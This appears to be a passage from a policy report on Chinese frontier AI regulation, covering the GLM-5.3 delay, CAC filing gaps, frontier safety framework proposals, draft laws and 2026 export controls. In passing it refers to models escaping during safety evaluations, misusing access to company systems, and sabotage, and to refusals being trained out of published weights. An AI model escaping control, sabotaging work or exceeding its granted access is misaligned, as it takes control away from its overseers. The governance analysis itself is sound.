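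Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese frontier safety framework in 2025. It sets "yellow lines", past which developers should take stronger precautions, and "red lines", past which they should suspend development or deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates the risk analysis based on this framework. A club would want a document like this from every frontier developer, but this one belongs to a research laboratory and a safety organisation, and it isn't clear that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai has bound itself to anything similar.

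### The GLM-5.3 delay and Moonshot's limits

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained it to do this in controlled environments. During the delay, the company planned to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners got early access.

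Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. These results gave the company some reason to worry, though it also had a commercial reason to advertise the model's strength.

The delay gave defenders a little time to repair flaws and Z.ai time to improve the model's refusals. It did not limit what anyone could do afterwards, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the published weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best models for finding exploits.

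Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which suggests that it didn't expect the results to stop the release. Under affirmative safety, the release would have depended on the results. Still, a Chinese developer delayed a release by two weeks in a very competitive market because of a dangerous capability, and said so publicly.

Concordia AI reported in late October 2026 that Moonshot was taking its own steps to curb the use of Kimi for cyber offence. About three months earlier, the British and American institutes had found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. New limits on the hosted service would make casual misuse harder, but they would not affect copies of the K3 weights that people had already downloaded.

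### Did a regulator require any of this?

No Chinese regulator is known to have ordered the GLM-5.3 delay, Moonshot's limits or DeepSeek's assessment. Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has said that China's frontier AI regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming (organised attempts to make a model misbehave). She said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. SemiAnalysis found no binding duty to carry out or publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, and CAICT plays a central role in these.

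Officials may still have made requests in private, but a judge couldn't credit the rules with a precaution on the strength of that possibility.

In one case, Chinese rules seem to have reduced what the public can see. Z.ai had published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. It later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville connects the change to Beijing's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. Keeping unpatched flaws secret can be sensible, but Z.ai claimed its list contained only flaws that were already public.

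Foreign regulation may be having more effect on disclosure. The news site Arab48 reported that in late August 2026 the European Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission did not name the companies or accuse them of violations. DeepSeek's assessment is titled "systemic risk", a term from the EU AI Act, and its five subjects closely match the hazards in the EU's Code of Practice. Concordia also says it took part in an EU workshop for outside evaluators. DeepSeek may have been preparing for European questions, although neither company has said so.

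### Did the rules produce these results?

The scores alone can't establish that China's rules allow or cause unsafe models. Officials review services, while several of the foreign evaluators ran the model weights alone. Outsiders also don't know whether officials have ever seen the version an evaluator tested, because the CAC announces so few changes to existing filings.

Most of the American comparison models were closed, so the gap between them and the Chinese models partly reflects closed versus open release. CAISI included an open American model, gpt-oss, in 2025, but its announcement gives only one figure, 8%, for the American models as a group.

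Safeguards also changed a good deal while the rules stayed much the same. Concordia found that DeepSeek's August 2026 version was substantially safer than the April one, although both were released under the same national standard. The developer's own choices are a more likely explanation for the improvement than the rules. So if the next Chinese model does well, that alone won't show that the filing system was responsible.

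The tests show that a company can be in the filing system and still publish a model that helps people build exploits. Whether the rules permit this depends on what they cover and what officials ask for. The national standard's 90% pass mark for content gives little reason to think officials would have caught this ability.

A better test of the rules would put the same questions, in Chinese and English, to one filed model's Chinese service and to its weights run on their own. Testing both languages matters because Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers differed so much between them, and its refusals of dangerous requests might too. Evaluators could then repeat the test on an equally capable open model from a country without a filing system. If the Chinese service refused far more than its own weights did, and the foreign developer's service showed no similar difference, that would be evidence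 that the filing system contributed to the refusals.

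## Could the filing rules be extended to frontier models and catastrophic risks?

China could extend the filing system fairly easily, because officials already examine chatbots before launch and can hold them back. Timing is a harder problem, because review begins when a company wants to offer a service to the public in mainland China, and a model can do serious harm before then. The company might use the model in-house, offer it only to customers abroad, or publish its weights. As written, the Interim Measures require no review in any of these cases.

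### One model from training to launch

Suppose a Chinese company finishes training a very capable model in January and opens a chatbot based on it to the Chinese public in August.

| Month | What the company does | Does filing review apply? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Finishes training | No | Thieves copy the weights |
| February | Lets staff use the model to write code | No | The model misuses its access to company systems |
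| April | Offers the model to customers abroad | No | A foreign user gets help with a weapon |
| May | Publishes the weights | No | Someone trains away the model's refusals |
| June | Applies to file the chatbot | Yes, for the first time | Officials see only the filtered service |
| August | Opens the chatbot in China | Filing complete | Later updates get little review |

Officials first see the model in June, five months after training ended and a month after its weights became available for anyone to download. If they found that it gave real help with making nerve agents, they could keep the chatbot off the Chinese market, but they could not recall the weights.

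Companies don't always follow this order. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Officials may well have tested the Kimi service by then. But the Measures contain no separate check on the weights, and they should, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

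If another company built a public service in China on those weights, officials would see that one use of the model, but only months after the model's release.

A rule that applies only once a model has customers will miss accidents during in-house use, which can happen even though outsiders can't query the model. A developer may give a new model wide access to the company's code and computers, and the escapes that the CAC described in September 2026 happened during safety evaluations.

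### A proposal to use the existing system

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) propose that the CAC also require developers to adopt a frontier safety framework (they call it a "policy") and pass dangerous-capability evaluations before it accepts a filing. They presented an earlier version, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, at a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

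Their legal argument has five steps:

1. China's leaders want the state to prepare for AI emergencies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.
2. These emergencies include catastrophes, since the National Emergency Response Plan lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.
3. Under Chinese law, emergency response starts before anything has gone wrong. The Emergency Response Law sets out four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for early signs, then respond, and finally help with recovery. TC260's emergency guide applies the same phases to AI.
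4. A frontier safety framework can do much of the work of the first two phases. The developer prepares by setting danger thresholds and planning precautions for each. It then monitors by testing its models regularly, much as the China Earthquake Administration watches for tremors.
5. Providers already have to keep safety documents and test their models before launch. Regulators could add the framework to the documents and dangerous capabilities to the tests.

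The third and fifth steps are the strongest. The second depends on an inference from a list that also includes network data security, so AI's inclusion doesn't show how much harm officials expect from it. The fourth shows that frameworks would fit Chinese emergency law, but not that the law requires them. None of the five steps gives the CAC an explicit power to refuse a filing because a model could help with weapons.

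Regulators would therefore have to put the duty in writing. Zhang and colleagues suggest a new TC260 standard, and cite the February 2024 warning about weapons and self-replication as a precedent. They also suggest including the duty in a future AI law, which would give it a firmer basis. A standard would be quicker, and officials could make it a condition of filing, as they already can with GB/T 45654-2025.

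At a minimum, the framework would list several danger thresholds above the model's current abilities and describe what the developer would do if the model reached each one. Regulators could require the Shanghai AI Laboratory's suite of frontier evaluations as the tests. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether developers would choose their own thresholds, as under SB 53, or the state would set them.

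One definition of an AI catastrophe is an event that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This threshold matches the most severe tier in China's own natural disaster plan, so regulators could adopt a precise definition without copying a foreign law.

"Passing" would need to be defined more carefully, because a high score on a test of pathogen knowledge is a warning sign. A certificate that the test had been run wouldn't show whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

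### Which gaps it would close

The proposal would most improve oversight of the public launch in August, when officials would finally get evidence about weapons and loss-of-control risks. Its effect on the other gaps depends on whether the framework covers only the filed service or everything the developer builds.

| Gap | If the framework covers only the filed service | If it covers all the developer's models |
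|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Open | Mostly closed for developers with a filed service |
| Services offered only abroad | Open | Closed for developers with a filed service |
| Published weights | Open unless the developer files first | Closed if the framework requires tests before publication |
| Developers with no public service in China | Open | Open |

Zhang and colleagues want precautions throughout research and development, which supports the wider reading. But they attach both additions to the filing stage, so the additions would not cover a laboratory that never offered a public service in China. Regulators could fix this by applying the duty to anyone who trains a sufficiently capable model.

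Open weights would also be a political problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, an article in *Science* with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba describes open-source exemptions as a pillar of Chinese AI regulation. Companies that have built their businesses on these exemptions would probably resist a test before every release.

### Could the regulators cope?

The CAC was already struggling with its workload in 2024, and dangerous-capability tests need biologists and security engineers. Testing whether a model helps novices in a laboratory also takes far longer than asking a chatbot a set of questions. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Xue Lan, chair of China's national AI governance expert committee, and two co-authors argue that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in responding to rapid technological change.

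There are few frontier models, though. The CAC announced 497 new generative AI filings in the first ten months of 2026. If 20 of them had been frontier models, only 4% would have needed the expensive tests. Sorting models this way would fit the aims of the CAC's director, who said in August 2024 that he wanted better standards for classification and grading, safety testing and emergency response, according to Bit Wise.

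The CAC could also outsource the tests. It has reportedly used outside agencies for content tests, and Chinese institutes already have suitable evaluations. There is precedent for involving other parts of the state too. In 2023, before the Interim Measures were final, officials used a 2018 assessment for new technologies that also involved the public security authorities. The CAC would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad test, and hiring them may take years.

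### Would review come too late?

As long as filing is what triggers the review, this objection holds for in-house use and often for weights. Zhang and colleagues reply that a good framework would require tests throughout development. That would work only if developers faced consequences before launch for breaking the framework. For instance, a developer that skipped an early test could be barred from filing the finished product.

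Some Chinese experts see less urgency, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). They argue that American companies will probably encounter new dangers first, so Chinese officials could watch what happens and block a risky release in time. People in Silicon Valley usually estimate that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind American ones.

The argument is reasonable for dangers that depend mainly on a model's general ability and that American companies disclose. It is much weaker for accidents caused by one developer's training methods or poor security, since an American laboratory may never have the same accident. Six months is also a short time to draft a rule, build tests and train inspectors. A country that plans to learn from others' accidents should have the legal power and the tests ready beforehand.

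### Competition, secrecy and censorship

Chinese developers would worry that the tests would delay them while foreign rivals launched. But competition weakens voluntary promises even more. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks, and none had done so by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Western companies also broke the promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

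A binding rule removes the advantage that a careless Chinese developer has over a careful one. It can't remove the advantage of careless developers in other countries, but the EU and California already require similar frameworks from large developers, so the extra burden on a Chinese company with customers there might be small. A narrow scope would also help limit the burden, because start-ups that build shopping assistants on another company's model have no reason to run a pathogen evaluation.

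Secrecy is harder to deal with, because if developers sent their frameworks and results only to the CAC, foreigners would know little more than they do now. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results. A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

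Regulators could require a public summary and keep the dangerous details confidential. Algorithm filings already include a text for publication, which could serve this purpose. The summary should give the model version, the tests, the testers, the results and any precautions that followed, because vague assurances would be useless.

Critics of censorship have reason to worry about giving the CAC more power. Tools that detect requests about pathogens can also be used to detect requests about protests. "Loss of control" is an especially risky phrase in a Chinese rule, since for the party it can include loss of political control. A regulator might also refuse a filing for political reasons and present this as a safety decision, which outsiders would find hard to challenge if the tests were secret.

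The CAC can already block any public chatbot over its content, so testing these chatbots for weapons risks would arguably add little to its power over them. Extending review to research and unreleased models would add much more. The safest design would give these new powers to technical testers who have no content duties, define the hazards by casualties and physical or economic damage, and exclude political questions. These limits would reduce the danger of political misuse but not remove it, because the same party leadership would oversee both the testers and the CAC.

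### Draft AI laws

A national AI law could specify who must test models and when. The State Council has indicated that AI legislation is in preparation, but the published drafts were written by scholars.

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the first of these drafts, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. It would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to run a risk management system, which is fairly close to a frontier safety framework. Cheung and Wang note that the group wrote it as independent research, without a request from the legislature or the State Council. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote a second draft.

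CSET has translated one of the scholars' drafts. Article 9 would require developers and providers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and set up human supervision and audits. Because the duty covers developers, it could apply to a model before it is offered to the public. But the article gives no thresholds or tests. The next article promotes building computing infrastructure, and the draft, like most Chinese AI policy, tries to serve both safety and development.

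A third group, at Nanjing University, released an "AI Basic Law 1.0" in April 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes it as a short statement of principles on which officials could base more specific rules. A law of this kind could authorise frontier tests but would leave the details to those officials. Expert drafts were still under discussion on 15 October 2026, when Concordia AI covered them in a brief.

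None of these drafts is in force, and a single AI law may not come soon. AI Safety in China reports that Zhang Linghan, who led one of the drafts, has argued that China is moving towards changing many separate laws, such as amending the Road Traffic Safety Law to cover assisted driving. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that academic debates had limited influence on policy. A club should therefore treat the drafts as evidence of what Chinese experts would accept, but should not yet credit the state for them.

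### Tiered rules for open weights

Chinese scholars have also proposed rules aimed directly at weights. In May 2026, at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers would file basic and general-purpose open technology with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
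- Developers would generally not open core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, goes further on catastrophic risk and proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would cover any model that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could help find system vulnerabilities.

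A laboratory could test for the weapons hazard on Huang's list. The cyber part, read literally, would bar most good coding models. It would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, which the company instead chose to delay by two weeks. Regulators would need to set a threshold for how much help a model may give.

Chen's middle and top tiers mix safety with national advantage. A model could count as "strategic" because it is dangerous or because it is valuable, and danger and value require different tests. Cheung and Wang think tiered control is gaining support, partly because an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained its logic to a general audience in July. But as of August 2026, it had not reached legislation.

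Officials appear to have the power to stop releases. Webster concludes from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not see them as an unacceptable risk. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might change Beijing's view. Even then, officials might require cleaner training data or stronger refusals and still allow open weights.

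China has strong reasons to keep its models open. Open models win users abroad and help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware. They also let government bodies and the military run a model offline, where no foreign supplier can cut off access. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, since most people lack the computers to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. This is somewhat reassuring for Beijing but less so for other countries, because a small group might need only a few good answers about a pathogen to cause harm.

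### The export controls of autumn 2026

Trade law now comes closest to providing a binding check on model weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, they would prohibit the export of six and require an export licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

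The proposed catalogue would require a licence to export a large model's weights, source code and other core technology if the model meets any of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, number of calls, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters, but none from DeepSeek or Z.ai did.

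The two numbers diverge because many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the model for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. It needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. If all its parameters were active, it would need about 4.3 × 10²⁶ and exceed the threshold easily.

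If China copied the thresholds of California and New York, its frontier rule would not currently apply to any released Chinese model. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover the largest ones. GLM-5.3 falls below both 10²⁶ operations and two trillion parameters, yet its offensive cyber skills worried its own developer. A sensible trigger would therefore also include measured abilities.

### Safety, trade or national advantage?

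A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the export controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who stressed national security and stopping the outflow of core technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and not directed at any specific country.

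Outsiders tend to see China's export controls as leverage in a trade dispute. *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (The National, 2026) quotes Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator now at the Asia Society, who saw Beijing "going full steam ahead" on controlling strategic exports despite its truce with Washington. It also quotes a consultant as saying that export control usually does not mean a ban.

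The thresholds for large models suggest that national advantage is the first priority. They identify technology worth keeping, and none of them measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A model could need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. ChinaTalk also describes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property.

Some other items have a clearer safety purpose. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting AI that generates evasive malware capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and a licence requirement for some AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. But export rules only restrict what leaves China, so a criminal inside the country could still use these tools.

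The draft would also restrict open weights less than its thresholds suggest. It excludes technology that is already public, and the government plans automatic licences for some open-source exports. Concordia AI, in its brief of 29 October, called the controls "not the end of open weight". As ChinaTalk points out, the exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the catalogue takes effect. That incentive works against safety.

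One part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports that had begun but were not complete by that date. Exports include licensing weights to a foreign user and a change of ownership to a foreign entity. The requirement would cover deals like Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded agent start-up Manus, which Chinese authorities had reversed.

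The form covers the recipient, the end use and any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests the last item may refer to open-source releases. The Commerce Ministry could therefore learn about some foreign deployments and weight releases that the CAC's filing system misses, but ChinaTalk's account of the form does not mention any requirement for safety tests.

| Move | Main aim | Status |
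|---|---|---|
| Scholars' draft AI laws | Safety and development | Proposals, no legal force |
| Chen's tiers for open weights | Safety and national advantage | Proposal, no legal force |
| Huang's list of weights that nobody may publish | Safety | Proposal, no legal force |
| Licences for exporting large models | Mainly national advantage, with a stated safety aim | Draft |
| Export bans on AI for attacks on critical systems | National security, including safety | Draft |
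| Registration before export | Oversight of technology leaving China | In force since 16 October 2026 |

The consultation on the catalogue ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal.

The ministry had considered harsher measures. According to CNAS (2026), it met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, up to a ban on public release. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Stronger protection against theft would help with catastrophic risk too, whatever the motive, because stolen weights carry the same dangers as published ones.

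### Changes that could support conditional recognition

A club that wanted to offer China conditional recognition could ask for these changes:

| Change | Who could make it | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A separate pass mark for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | TC260 and the standards authorities | The tests and results for each frontier model |
| A frontier safety framework as part of filing, with a public summary | The CAC | Published summaries and a sample of full texts |
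| Written grounds for delaying a model over catastrophic risk | The CAC and ministries | At least one case, or records of thorough tests that found no problem |
| Review of frontier models before in-house use | The CAC and ministries | Dated notices from developers |
| The same tests before a launch abroad | The CAC or the Commerce Ministry | A match between tested and released versions |
| Tests of weights before publication, without filters and after attempts to remove refusals | The CAC or the Commerce Ministry | Test reports dated before the release |
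| Reports of escapes, sabotage and stolen weights, even without harm | The CAC and ministries | Confidential access to the reports |

Regulators could require the full review for any model that used at least 10²⁵ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or shows dangerous abilities in a short test. The test is meant to catch smaller models, and officials would need to update it often.

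The first two changes should come soonest because they need no new law and use documents and tests that companies already prepare. Once they are working, a club could recognise China's review of hosted services for a year. This recognition should exclude open weights until developers are required to test them before publication. It would lapse if, by the end of the year, China had not adopted written grounds for delaying a dangerous model.
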